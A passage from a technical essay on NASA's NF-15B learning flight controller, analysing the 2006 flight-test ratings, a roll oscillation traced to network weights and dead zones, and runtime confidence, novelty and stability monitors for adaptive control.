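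That judgement holds for this crew and this control room. Whether a defect is minor depends on the people who compensate for it, and the same defect could be serious for an airline pilot who flies the aircraft twice a month with nobody checking the switches. The published accounts list neither the individual defects nor the work-arounds, so an outside reader cannot tell how much effort each one took. The number of defects matters as well as their severity, since every work-around adds a step to a sequence that already had up to 14.

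### Unwanted disengagements

Tight limits on a network will sometimes stop it when nothing is wrong. Napolitano and colleagues treated this as a trade-off from the start and tuned the limiter for the best ratio of correct detections to false alarms. The persistence counter also reduces false alarms, by keeping a momentary excursion from ending a test.

Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disengaged the network 14 times. They don't give the number of engagements or hours, so a rate can't be calculated, and they don't separate false alarms from justified trips. Bomben and colleagues report no nuisance trips with normal piloting technique in the 2006 flights and a few disengagements when the pilots flew aggressively.

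In simulations of the improved controller, Larson and colleagues found that the limiter was "too efficient" in a few cases and switched off the network within a few frames of engagement or during the manoeuvre. This happened with the largest simulated failures, when a pilot would most want the network's help, and usually because the pitch command moved too fast. The team got around the problem by repeating the runs with recorded pilot inputs, since a human pilot compensated for some of the instability.

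A disengagement on the NF-15B did little harm because the damage was simulated. When the conventional control laws took over, the simulated failure also ended, and the pilot was flying a healthy aircraft again. If a tail surface had really jammed, a disengagement would have left the pilot flying a damaged aircraft with control laws designed for an undamaged one.

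## NASA's NF-15B in flight: an oscillation that adaptation helped to cause

The limits and crew rules on the NF-15B guarded against sudden wrong commands and untested settings. The 2006 flights revealed a different hazard. With one tail surface frozen and the network learning, one of the two pilots ran into a rolling oscillation while flying in formation. The network had adapted to the frozen surface in a way that made the aircraft roll oddly, and a setting meant to restrain learning kept the network from correcting this.

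### The two flying tasks

Two project pilots, called A and B in the published accounts, rated the aircraft at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They flew it undamaged, then with a simulated failure and learning off, then with the same failure and learning on. Bomben and colleagues add that the pilots sometimes pushed and pulled the stick in a training manoeuvre before the rated task, so that the network's weights would start changing early.

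In the formation task, the pilot held a position beside an F-18 in level flight ("fine tracking"), moved above or below it, and then returned with increasing aggressiveness ("gross acquisition"). Desired performance required keeping the F-18's wingtip missile launcher lined up with a ring over its cockpit for 75% of the time.

In the other task, the F-18 flew a steady 3 g turn and the NF-15B pilot followed 1,000 to 1,500 feet behind, holding a fixed gunsight on it. Desired fine tracking meant an error of no more than 5 mils for 75% of the time. A mil is about a thousandth of a radian, so 5 mils at 1,000 feet is about 5 feet.

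### The two rating scales

The pilots rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) presents the scale as a series of yes-or-no decisions. If the pilot cannot control the aircraft in the task, the rating is 10. If the pilot can control it but finds it unacceptable for its purpose, the rating is 7, 8 or 9, which engineers call Level 3. An acceptable aircraft that still needs improvement gets 4, 5 or 6 (Level 2), and a satisfactory one gets 1, 2 or 3 (Level 1). A change from 3 to 4 matters more than a change from 2 to 3 because it means the aircraft is no longer satisfactory without improvement.

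A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) can start when an aircraft responds late or in an unexpected way. The pilot's corrections are then out of step with the motion and keep it going. On the six-point PIO scale, 1 means no undesirable motion. Ratings of 2 and 3 mean undesirable motions, which at 3 reduce the pilot's accuracy or require considerable effort. At 4, an oscillation develops when the pilot tries to control the aircraft tightly, but it does not grow. At 5 it grows, and the pilot has to release or freeze the stick. At 6, ordinary flying is enough to start a growing oscillation.

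### What the pilots reported

The table gives the formation ratings for fine tracking and oscillation. The angle is the position of the frozen left stabilator relative to trim. Pilot B sometimes rated pitch and lateral (sideways and rolling) motion separately.

| Failure | Pilot | Fine tracking, learning off | Fine tracking, learning on | PIO, learning off | PIO, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
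| None | A | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| None | B | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| 0° | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, falling to 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 lateral | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 lateral |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 lateral | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 lateral |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 lateral | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 lateral |

Pilot B's flight at −2 degrees is the strongest evidence against the network. B found the damaged aircraft satisfactory with learning off, but with learning on, the lateral handling was unacceptable and the oscillation rating rose from 2 to 5. The evidence at 0 degrees is weaker, because B gave an oscillation rating of 4 even with learning off. At −4 degrees, nominally the worst failure, B rated the lateral axis 4 and encountered no oscillation.

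Pilot A had a better experience. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes write that A had no oscillation in the formation cases, although their table gives "4 to 3" at 0 degrees. Bomben and colleagues explain the two numbers by reporting that A noticed a tendency to oscillate at first, and that the handling improved markedly after about 30 seconds of formation flying, when the recorded weights also changed. At −2 degrees, A described the aircraft as much closer to the undamaged one. This is consistent with the flight data, in which the aircraft's natural pitching motion quickened from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second and, near that frequency, the unwanted roll caused by a pitch input fell by about 30%.

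The pattern changed in 3 g tracking. At 0 degrees, Pilot A's gross acquisition rating improved from 5 to 3, meeting the project's target of a one-level improvement in handling, but fine tracking stayed at 4 and the oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 3. Pilot B's oscillation rating at 0 degrees worsened from 2 to 5 in pitch but improved from 2 to 1 laterally. At −2 degrees, B's fine tracking rating worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 laterally. The oscillation that B experienced laterally in formation flight therefore occurred mainly in pitch during the turns. The engineers' detailed explanation covers only formation flight and may not account for the turns.

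### Tracing the oscillation to two weights

Standard control engineering tools are designed for systems with fixed properties, so they are hard to use on a network that keeps changing. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes therefore took the weights recorded at the end of each formation task and held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft and controller. They could then calculate the aircraft's response to stick movements at each frequency, and change one weight at a time.

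In Pilot B's runs at 0 and −2 degrees, the calculated roll response dropped off sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second, a sign of more complicated dynamics than the first-order lag of a normal aircraft. Sideways stick also pitched the aircraft in the opposite direction from the other runs. Engineers had no established criteria for such asymmetric behaviour, so Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could not say whether the reversal contributed to the oscillation.

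WQ4, the fourth weight in the pitch network, was by far the largest contributor to the odd roll response. It fed a roll signal into the pitch command. With a stabilator frozen, moving the stick sideways also pitches the aircraft, and WQ4 helped to cancel that pitching but distorted the roll in doing so.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recalculated the −2 degree run twice, leaving the other weights as recorded:

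| Calculation | WQ4 | WP1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded in flight | 0.33 | −0.15 | Distorted roll response |
| WQ4 removed | 0 | −0.15 | More normal roll, but more unwanted pitching from sideways stick |
| WP1 at its limit | 0.33 | −0.50 | Roll response as desired, with no apparent drawback |

WP1 is the first weight in the roll network. The corresponding weight in the pitch network acts on the main pitch command, so WP1 presumably acts on the main roll command, and a more negative value strengthens that command. The calculation suggests that the network could have kept the benefit of WQ4 and also corrected the roll.

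WP1 also explains the mild rating at −4 degrees. WQ4 was nearly as troublesome in that run, with its third-highest value of the series, but WP1 counteracted its effect. It is less clear why WP1 had moved further in that run. The roll weights changed mostly when the failure began, and the larger offset jolted the aircraft more, so the more severe failure may have given the roll network more to learn from.

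The recalculations are good evidence of how the aircraft would respond with a given set of weights, but weaker evidence of what would have happened in flight. With a different WP1, Pilot B would have moved the stick differently, and the other weights would then have changed differently too. The trouble affected pitch as well as roll. Burken and colleagues plot a −2 degree formation run in which the pitch stick and the pitch rate were out of phase.

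### A dead zone sized on a healthy aircraft

The dead zone kept WP1 from changing. The dead zone's threshold was 120% of the errors that moderately aggressive flying of an undamaged aircraft produced in the simulator.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the simulated roll error reached 5 degrees per second and the threshold was therefore 6. A roll oscillation with errors of 4 degrees per second would not change the weight, however long it lasted.

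Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, so roll errors stayed below the threshold of the dead zone on WP1's learning signal, even while Pilot B was oscillating. The dead zone therefore removed all the errors generated during the tracking. In the run that Burken and colleagues plot, the stabilator froze at 7 seconds, most of the roll adaptation was over by 9 seconds, and fine tracking began at 55 seconds.

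The design made this worse by giving each weight its own dead zone. Burken and colleagues found that the dead zone for the first roll weight blocked almost all the information, while the dead zone for the sixth let almost all of it through. Some weights could therefore keep adapting while others that might have balanced them stayed fixed.

The engineers had reasoned that an error no larger than those a healthy aircraft produces needs no correction. But even a small oscillation can be dangerous because of its timing and persistence. The simulator manoeuvres probably made this worse, because vigorous flying produces larger errors than holding a steady formation and so leads to a higher threshold.

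A smaller dead zone also has a drawback, because a network without one adapts constantly to trivial errors and its weights can climb to their limits. A related problem appeared in later flights with the same controller, in which larger changes to the canards' response made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that adaptation helped a great deal at first. For one large failure, it raised the phase margin, the extra lag that the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from about 17 to 46 degrees.

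The weights did not settle, however. When the pilot again swept the stick through a range of frequencies, they moved again and one reached its limit. The match to the reference model improved, but the controller's gain kept rising, which reduced its stability margin at high frequencies and could in time have set the airframe vibrating. The controller did not measure that margin. Bosworth notes that adaptation would respond only once oscillations began. With a wide dead zone, it might not respond even then.

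### Pilots who were learning too

On the first attempt at the 0 degree failure, Pilot A called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" and rated gross acquisition 6 and fine tracking 5. A fault in a flight control channel then ended the flight before the pilot could try the same failure with the network on. On a later flight with the same failure, Pilot A rated both tasks 3.

The simulated failure had not changed, but A had become used to it, so the effect of adaptation depends on which of A's flights is the baseline. The network improved the handling from Level 2 to Level 1 compared with A's first flight, but made no difference to either handling rating compared with the later one.

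Cooper and Harper described the underlying difficulty in 1969, calling the pilot an adaptive controller who can achieve much the same performance in aircraft of very different quality by using attention needed for other duties. Their scale takes that effort into account, so A's better ratings suggest that the damaged aircraft took less effort to fly as well as being easier to fly accurately. Bomben and colleagues proposed using guest pilots, who would meet the larger failures without first practising on the smaller ones.

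Practice also changed the data the network learned from. In formation flight, the pilots unconsciously added some sideways stick movement to each pitch input to cancel the roll that the frozen stabilator caused. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that this ties the aircraft's pitch and roll responses together and could affect how the network's weights adjust.

As a simplified example, let φ₁ be the pitch command entering the pitch network and φ₄ the roll command, with weights W₁ and W₄. Together they contribute W₁φ₁ + W₄φ₄ to the output. If the pilot always moves the stick along the same diagonal, φ₄ is roughly *k*φ₁ for a constant *k*. The contribution becomes (W₁ + *k*W₄)φ₁, so only the sum W₁ + *k*W₄ affects the aircraft. With *k* = 0.5, the pair W₁ = 0.2, W₄ = 0 gives the same output as W₁ = 0, W₄ = 0.4.

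While the stick moves only along the diagonal, the flight data cannot distinguish the two pairs of weights. When the pilot moves the stick purely sideways, φ₁ is zero, and one pair gives no pitch correction while the other gives a substantial one. The network may thus learn weights that suit one pilot's habit in one task and fail when the pilot does something else. This explanation for WQ4's growth in B's flights is unproven, but it would be consistent with WQ4 being highest in B's runs even though A flew the same failures.

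Pilot B also said that, on one tracking flight, the aircraft did not tend to oscillate when B used gentler inputs. Bomben and colleagues found that the pilots compensated well for the frozen surface in pitch tasks and less well in tasks that needed lateral motion. A good result with Pilot A was therefore evidence about A, the task and the weights that A's flying had produced. Having an identical aircraft and identical software at take-off was not enough reason to expect the same result with B.

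### Milder failures and the need for tuning

The simulated failures left the network less to correct than its designers had expected. The canard failures reduced stability less in flight than in simulation. The frozen stabilator greatly changed the aircraft's measured response, but the pilots gave it ratings that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes called "disappointingly benign" once they were familiar with it. One method used flight and simulator measurements to predict Cooper-Harper ratings between 6.5 and 8.4 for the 0 degree failure with learning off. The pilots' ratings for fine tracking in formation were better, at 3 to 5.

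Part of the gap came from the conventional controller, whose integrators, which respond to accumulated error, already compensated for much of the damage. Bomben and colleagues concede that this made the network's contribution hard to determine. In the largest canard failure of the 2006 flights, adaptation returned Pilot A's formation ratings to those of the undamaged aircraft, and the oscillation rating fell from 4 to 1. Pilot B's rating for fine tracking in formation improved from 4 to 2, but B's lateral handling in the 3 g turns got worse with learning on, as it had in formation with the frozen stabilator.

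Before the flights, NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) had already reported trouble with this combination of controller and network when control surfaces failed. The original conventional controller mixed yaw with roll, assuming the aircraft was intact. With a frozen stabilator, this mixing added to the unwanted coupling even when the network was on. The engineers replaced the yaw part with a simpler design. They also had to do much of the fine-tuning by trial and error in a piloted simulator, where they would normally have used linear models.

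Bomben and colleagues write that the amount of tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure." If engineers adjust a controller until it works with a frozen stabilator, a successful flight in that condition is little evidence that it would work with a missing wingtip.

The criticism has limits. The controller received no information about which failure the crew had selected, and the same network handled two quite different kinds of failure. According to Bomben and colleagues, the network also did no harm when the aircraft was undamaged. Even so, the flights support a claim about only a few failures at one speed and altitude.

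### The hazard entry before and after the flights

The following entry is an illustration, not a NASA document. It shows how an engineer might have filled in the six fields before the 2006 flights, and then how they would have to be filled in given the results.

| Field | Before the flights | After the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Pilot-induced oscillation with a frozen stabilator | The same, with a lateral oscillation in formation that can grow when learning is on |
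| Cause | The frozen surface slows the pitch response and couples pitch with roll | Also: WQ4 feeds roll into pitch while WP1 barely moves (learning); diagonal stick movements shape the weights (people) |
| Operating conditions | 20,000 feet, Mach 0.75; left stabilator at 0, −2 or −4 degrees; learning on | The same, with the task, the pilot and the final weights recorded for each run |
| Control | The network reduces the coupling; the pilot eases off or disengages | The pilot eases off or disengages; no tight formation with learning on until engineers have changed the dead zones |
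| Evidence | Piloted simulation | Ratings from both pilots; recorded weights; recalculations with WQ4 at 0 and WP1 at −0.50, neither of them flown |
| Assumption to watch | Roll errors below the dead zone are harmless | No sustained roll oscillation occurs below the dead zone; a control engineer checks roll rate and stick position after every run |

The largest correction is that the later entry adds the network, which the earlier entry lists as a control, to the causes. An engineer who treats "the network reduces the coupling" as settled has no reason to look for coupling that the network creates.

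Engineers could have tested the assumption about small errors before flight by feeding a small, sustained roll oscillation into the learning rule in simulation and checking whether WP1 changed. They would not have needed to predict which weights the network would learn, but someone would have had to write the assumption down, because the 120% figure by itself looks like a tuning constant rather than a statement about safety.

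The engineers needed both the pilots' ratings and the recorded weights to find the problem. If they had seen only Pilot A's ratings, they would have had reason to think all was well. They also could not have told from the weights alone that Pilot B was struggling. Comparing the crew's procedures with the old entry would not have revealed the problem, because the procedures had not changed and the crew could have made every selection correctly.

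### What the improved controller changed

The engineers redesigned the adaptive part and flew it on the same aircraft. Burken and colleagues describe five changes.

The revised controller no longer fed the conventional controller's error correction into the network. That correction and the learning signal came from the same error, so they usually had the same sign. In the learning rule, the weight changes in proportion to −Zφ, where Z is the learning signal and φ the input. If φ is roughly *c*Z, with *c* positive, the change is proportional to −*c*Z², which is negative whether the error is positive or negative. Errors of either sign therefore push the weight in the same direction, and the controller's gain climbs. The delay between the computers added errors that learning could not remove, and these pushed the weight further. Oscillations then increased the error, which made the gain climb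 faster. The old controller had needed its large dead zones and weight limits partly to contain this growth.

With that input gone, the engineers could replace the separate dead zones with a single one for each axis. They set the roll dead zone at an error of 2 degrees per second. When they ran inputs recorded from the old controller through the new setting, much more information reached the first roll weight.

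The yaw network now learned from errors in sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through the air. To make up for the slower learning that the new inputs caused, the engineers raised the adaptation gain, and then added a rule to reduce it during vigorous manoeuvres:

Ĝ = G / (1 + φᵀRφ)

Here Ĝ is the gain in use and R is a table of scaling constants. Large inputs make the denominator large and slow the learning. Finally, the engineers added weight decay, which multiplies each old weight by a number below 1 at every update, so a weight shrinks unless errors keep renewing it.

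With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error in rolls from one bank angle to another was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation. The old network did not reduce this error, but the new one reduced it to about 7 degrees per second. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one.

The tracking errors are the more convincing result, though pilots cannot repeat their inputs exactly. The average pilot ratings rest on very few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more. The published figures reproduce the average of 4 if pilot A's 5 and 3 are averaged with pilot B's 4, but this includes A's unpractised first flight. Without that flight the average is 3.5, and the gain from the new network looks small. The old network's 5 matches the average of A's 3 and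 B's lateral 7. This average obscures the difference between a satisfied pilot and one who found the aircraft unacceptable, and B's 7 is the rating that matters for safety.

### The X-15 accident and later flights

An earlier adaptive controller contributed to a pilot's death. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 rocket plane when an electrical disturbance during the climb distracted him and slightly degraded his control, according to NASA. The aircraft reached 266,000 feet, drifted off its heading and entered a spin (NASA, *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*). Adams recovered into an inverted dive at Mach 4.7, but as the air thickened, the adaptive control system set the aircraft oscillating, and the aircraft broke up. The system adjusted its own gains but contained no neural network. As on the NF-15B, adaptation contributed to an oscillation that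 it should have damped. But Adams also had electrical and instrument failures to deal with, and unlike the NF-15B's pilot, he could not return to a healthy aircraft by switching off an experiment. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident up to then to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

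Learning and adaptive controllers have flown since, usually with tighter restrictions on what can change in flight. NASA later tested adaptive control on a full-scale F-18, and Pavlock, Larson and Less describe the research interface and the measures to reduce risk. The aircraft kept its standard control laws, and the pilot could switch back to them. In about 2016 the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated an adaptive controller from the University of Illinois, intended for any aircraft with electronic flight controls. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* presents it as much more robust than the X-15's. Neither controller was a neural network of the kind used on the NF-15B.

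Researchers can take more risks with small drones because nobody is on board. In 2022 a group at the California Institute of Technology flew a drone with Neural-Fly, a controller that learns to compensate for wind. The group trained a deep neural network beforehand and fixed its weights. In flight, only the small set of coefficients that combine the network's outputs could adapt, which kept the adapting part simple enough for a stability analysis.

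Developers have mostly moved neural-network training for crewed aircraft to the ground. From December 2022 the US military research agency DARPA flew neural-network agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 it tested them in simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control. In 2025 Saab and the company Helsing flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter, also with a pilot aboard. The X-62A agents learned in simulation, and engineers revised the software between flights, so they had a fixed version to check before each take-off. The NF-15B's engineers had no such version, because its neural network's weights changed during flight in ways that depended on the pilot.

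## Monitors that estimate whether a learning controller can be trusted

The NF-15B's floating limiter reacted to sudden commands whatever their cause. Researchers on the same F-15 programme also built monitors that estimate during a flight how well the controller is learning. They tested these monitors mainly in simulation.

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains why such monitors seemed necessary. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not approved any learning flight controller for civil airspace, and certifiers often wanted failure rates below one in a billion. Jacklin saw two ways to make up for the missing proof of reliability. Developers could limit what the controller had to do until they could test it fully, or they could deploy it with tools that assess it continuously.

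### An output with an error bar

NASA's confidence tool calculates a range around the network's output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. A narrow range means high confidence. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe a Bayesian calculation, which treats the weights as uncertain quantities and uses the training data to reduce the uncertainty. They do not print the formula. The standard one for a neural network is

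σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g, with A = αI + βH

- σ² is the variance of the output. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% range is the output plus or minus 1.96σ.
- 1/β is the variance of the noise in the data, which would remain even if the weights were perfect.
- g lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight.
- H adds up the products ggᵀ over all past data, so it grows as the network meets more varied inputs.
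- α is the strength of the starting assumption that the weights are near zero, and I is the identity matrix.
- A⁻¹ is the remaining uncertainty in the weights. It shrinks as H grows.

The second term is large when the network's output for the current input depends on weights that past data did little to determine. *Construction of Confidence Intervals for Neural Networks* derives similar intervals by least squares, using a linear approximation of the network around its current weights. *Construction of Confidence Intervals for Neural Networks Based on Least Squares Estimation* also uses this approximation to detect ill-conditioned networks, in which the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined.

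The NF-15B pilots' habit of moving the stick diagonally could produce that condition. In the 2006 controller, the output was a weighted sum of the inputs, so g is the input list φ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network has learned from 100 readings, all with a pitch command of 1 and a roll command of 0.5, and that α = 1 and β = 100. The 95% range is about ±0.2 for another diagonal command of the same size, but about ±1.8 for a roll command of 1 with no pitch command. The range becomes nine times wider before the network has made any mistake, because the readings don't show the effects of pitch and roll separately.

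The formula also shows how a failure can lower confidence. For a network of this kind, the second term depends on the inputs, not the errors, so a frozen tail surface widens the range only if the inputs change or the tool re-estimates β from recent errors. A tool that kept the old β and weighted all past data equally would keep reporting high confidence based on data from the undamaged aircraft.

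### What the tool did in simulation

Gupta and Schumann ran an F-15 simulation three times, with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds each time. In the first run, the aircraft was undamaged. The network made a small correction for inaccuracies in the aircraft model, and confidence fell during adaptation and then recovered. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the moment of the command, at a different angle in each run. The network's output had to be much larger, and the error band was much wider. The third run was close to the limit of stability, and the network's output oscillated widely while confidence stayed very low.

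Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later simulated a canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, the same altitude and speed as the NF-15B's rated flights. After the failure, the pilot made a series of doublets, quick stick movements one way and then the other, which exposed the damage and gave the network data to learn from. The band was narrow before the failure, widened substantially after it, and was much narrower again during later commands, although the network was still adapting.

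Both papers plot these changes but don't state how many seconds the band took to narrow. A crew would need that figure to decide how long to wait before flying a demanding manoeuvre. The recovery also depended on stick movements, so a pilot who flew gently after the damage might have to wait longer.

A plot in the slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* (Jacklin, 2006) shows high confidence in pitch and small control errors for a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator. This is encouraging, but a monitor should be tested on whether its signal worsens before the control errors do. If both change together, the errors alone would have been enough to reveal the problem.

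High confidence also did not mean that the network had made the aircraft easier to fly. Gupta and colleagues changed the canards' response to between −0.5 and 2 times its normal strength. The network noticeably reduced the initial pitch disturbance for the negative settings but made no difference to the smaller disturbances from the positive ones. It also made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to the stick afterwards. In another test, they compared the undamaged aircraft with a damaged one whose network had finished training. The damaged aircraft had a slower natural pitching motion, at 2.02 radians per second instead of 2.9, and a longer equivalent time delay, at 0.026 seconds instead of 0.005, although they did not consider that delay large.

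### The envelope tool

The companion envelope tool gets much less explanation. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications* (Gupta, Guenther and colleagues) states that both tools use Bayesian methods and provide information on handling qualities. This information goes to whatever plans the flight, which could be a program on a spacecraft but was the pilot on the F-15.

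A flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres that an aircraft can safely fly. A tool to help pilots stay within it could evaluate the variance formula at nearby conditions as well as the present one. A pilot at Mach 0.75 could then see that the error bar stays narrow down to Mach 0.65 and widens sharply below that, and plan the approach to landing accordingly. This would show where the network has enough data, but finding where the damaged airframe is strong enough to fly requires a model of the structure.

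By 2026, aerospace researchers were proposing a controller that acts on the same quantity. It learns a neural model of the aircraft from data and uses the uncertainty in the model's parameters to avoid conditions that the data do not cover, so designers need not specify the limits by hand. This saves work, but it leaves reviewers without a written list of limits to compare with the hazard analysis.

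### High confidence in a wrong answer

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues report in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that the confidence tool cannot distinguish local from global learning solutions. Many learning rules change the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. If the error has two low points, the weights can settle in the shallower one, because every small step away increases the error. The data can then confine the weights to a narrow range around an inferior solution.

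This problem applies mainly to networks with hidden layers, which the tool also supports. When the output is a weighted sum with one weight per input, as on the NF-15B in 2006, the squared error has no separate low points. It can still have a flat valley, where many combinations of weights fit equally well, but the error bar does give a warning in that case.

Consistently false data can mislead the tool whatever the network's structure. If a dirty sensor gave steady low readings, the swimming pool's network would fit them closely, and its error bar would shrink while the water became dangerous. The calculation measures only how well the network fits the readings, so only an independent measurement, such as the morning hand test, can reveal the error.

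Learning can also go wrong when the controller is performing well. Jacklin and colleagues describe a controller that already works well and therefore barely changes its commands. The sensor readings still fluctuate because of noise, and the learning rule starts to relate the tiny changes in command to that noise. Engineers can stop learning when errors are small, or they can add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative. The deliberate movements make the flying slightly worse, and both remedies are hard to verify mathematically.

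### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A group at West Virginia University that included Yan Liu and Bojan Cukic monitored the data entering the network. Their controller, an earlier one in the F-15 programme, used a different kind of network to learn errors in the aircraft model. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* describes a novelty detector that encloses ordinary flight data in the smallest possible sphere. A new data point z counts as familiar if

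‖z − a‖² ≤ R²

where a is the centre of the sphere and R its radius. Flight data rarely fill a neat ball, so the group first transformed them in a way that lets the boundary follow an irregular shape. Only the points on the boundary determine it, which keeps the check fast. Engineers can place the alarm threshold further out, which reduces false alarms but also lets more abnormal points pass.

The group recorded 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, or 800 data points, to set the boundary. They then simulated two failures in separate runs of about 10 seconds, or 200 points each. In one, the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. Both failures began at the 100th point, about 5 seconds in. The novelty measure rose after that point in both runs, and it rose more for the aileron failure, which was the more serious.

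Two sudden failures are an easy test for such a detector. A forty-second recording cannot include every ordinary turn, climb and gust, so a detector trained on it would probably also flag a good deal of harmless flying. The engineers would need many hours of varied normal flight to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate.

The group proposed using the detector as a filter that admits or blocks unusual data before they reach the network. The network needs to learn from unusual data caused by damage to the aircraft, but it should not learn from unusual data caused by a broken sensor. Distance from the sphere cannot distinguish the two cases, so the filter also needs information about the aircraft, such as a comparison between two sensors that should agree.

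A detector can also miss drift when each input stays within its usual range but the correct response to it changes, as at the pool with the new opening roof. The West Virginia detector is partly protected against this because its data include the aircraft model's errors as well as sensor readings.

### Checking whether learning settles

The same group built a second monitor to check whether the network's learning was approaching a steady state. It uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity V that also appears in the stability proof for the NF-15B. V must be zero at the steady state, positive everywhere else, and must never increase from one learning step to the next:

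V(n+1) − V(n) ≤ 0

The monitor, unlike the proof, calculates V or a similar function from the network's actual state in flight. If the value rises, learning may be unstable.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, whose correct value is 2. Each learning step moves w by η times the remaining distance, and V = (w − 2)² is the squared error. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.5, V falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25 and learning settles. If η is 2.2, each step overshoots so far that V grows by 44%, and the monitor should give an alarm.

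Now suppose a faulty sensor makes 3 look like the correct value. The monitor has no access to the true value, so it has to measure V from 3. With η at 0.5, V falls from 9 to 2.25 to about 0.56, and the weight settles smoothly on the wrong number. This means learning can be stable and still harmful. In the NF-15B's formation flights, some weights had nearly stopped changing while pilot B was trying to control a roll oscillation, so a monitor that checked only the weights could have reported that the network was healthy.

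He, Lee and Davies (2012) warned that the pilot and a learning controller can adapt to each other in harmful ways. A stability monitor that covers only the network would miss an oscillation that also depends on the pilot.

Learning can also be dangerous if it settles too slowly. Jacklin points out that Lyapunov proofs do not guarantee how fast learning converges, and that a damaged aircraft may need useful learning within seconds. Yerramalla's *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (2005) develops a method that predicts from the size of a disturbance how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. The monitor can use this prediction as a deadline. If the method predicts 40 cycles and the network runs 20 a second, the network should settle within 2 seconds.

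To save computing power, the West Virginia group allowed the stability monitor to stay off in flight conditions that engineers had judged safe. The hazard analysis should list the safety of those conditions as an assumption to watch. Jacklin notes that a Lyapunov proof depends on a mathematical description of the aircraft and no longer applies if damage changes the aircraft. The monitor might therefore be off in a condition that was safe only before the damage.

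The group also combined the outputs of several monitors into one measure of confidence, which is easier for a pilot to read. Combining monitors helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three monitors all take their data from the same faulty sensor, their agreement adds little.

### Later monitors and drift

More recent monitors handle inputs with far more dimensions, such as camera images. Koutsoukos lists tests on airport images, a self-driving simulator and an autonomous underwater vehicle in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. One method is a deep-network version of the enclosing sphere. Another, conformal anomaly detection, compares each new input with a calibration set of ordinary examples held out from training.

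The conformal method scores how strange each input is. If k of the n calibration examples score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). An engineer who accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs sets the alarm to sound when the p-value is 0.01 or less. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below 1% as long as ordinary inputs in service resemble the calibration set.

The number of calibration examples limits how rare false alarms can be. With 999 examples, the smallest possible p-value is one in a thousand. A false-alarm chance of one in a million on a single input would require 999,999 examples. Designers can instead combine evidence from a sequence of inputs, but the alarm then comes later.

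Drift makes the calibration set out of date. If harmless changes such as new lighting or a new camera make ordinary inputs look stranger, false alarms exceed the rate the engineer chose. Some monitors also calculate the strangeness score from the network's own internal signals, which change when an adaptive network's weights change, even if the inputs stay the same. The evidence for such a monitor therefore needs a record of the weights, as does the evidence for the network.

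Some researchers let the monitor adapt too. In one design, the monitor runs alongside an image classifier and flags inputs that seem to belong to a new class. A person labels these inputs, and the labels are used to update both the monitor and the classifier. This keeps the monitor current, but makes its reliability depend on the person's labels. A tired operator who accepts the classifier's suggestion every time would train the monitor to treat new dangers as normal.

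### When switching to the fallback is hazardous

An alarm is useful only if a safe action follows it. On an earlier version of the F-15 research aircraft, Tech Briefs reports, the pilot could switch quickly from the experimental mode to a safe conventional one. Whether the conventional mode is safe depends on the state of the aircraft at that moment. There are three main responses to an alarm, each with its own hazard:

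| Response | Where it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator and leave the network on | Slow faults that leave time to think | The operator reacts late or ignores the warning |
| Stop learning but keep the present weights | New data look unreliable and the weights worked well until now | The weights were already wrong, or conditions go on changing |
| Fade to the fallback | The network's commands are dangerous | The fallback cannot handle the present condition |

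Jacklin and colleagues propose using the confidence tool's output to stop and start adaptation, which corresponds to the second response. This response keeps the correction that the network has already learned, which matters on an aircraft with real damage. The third response removes that correction, possibly when the aircraft depends on it.

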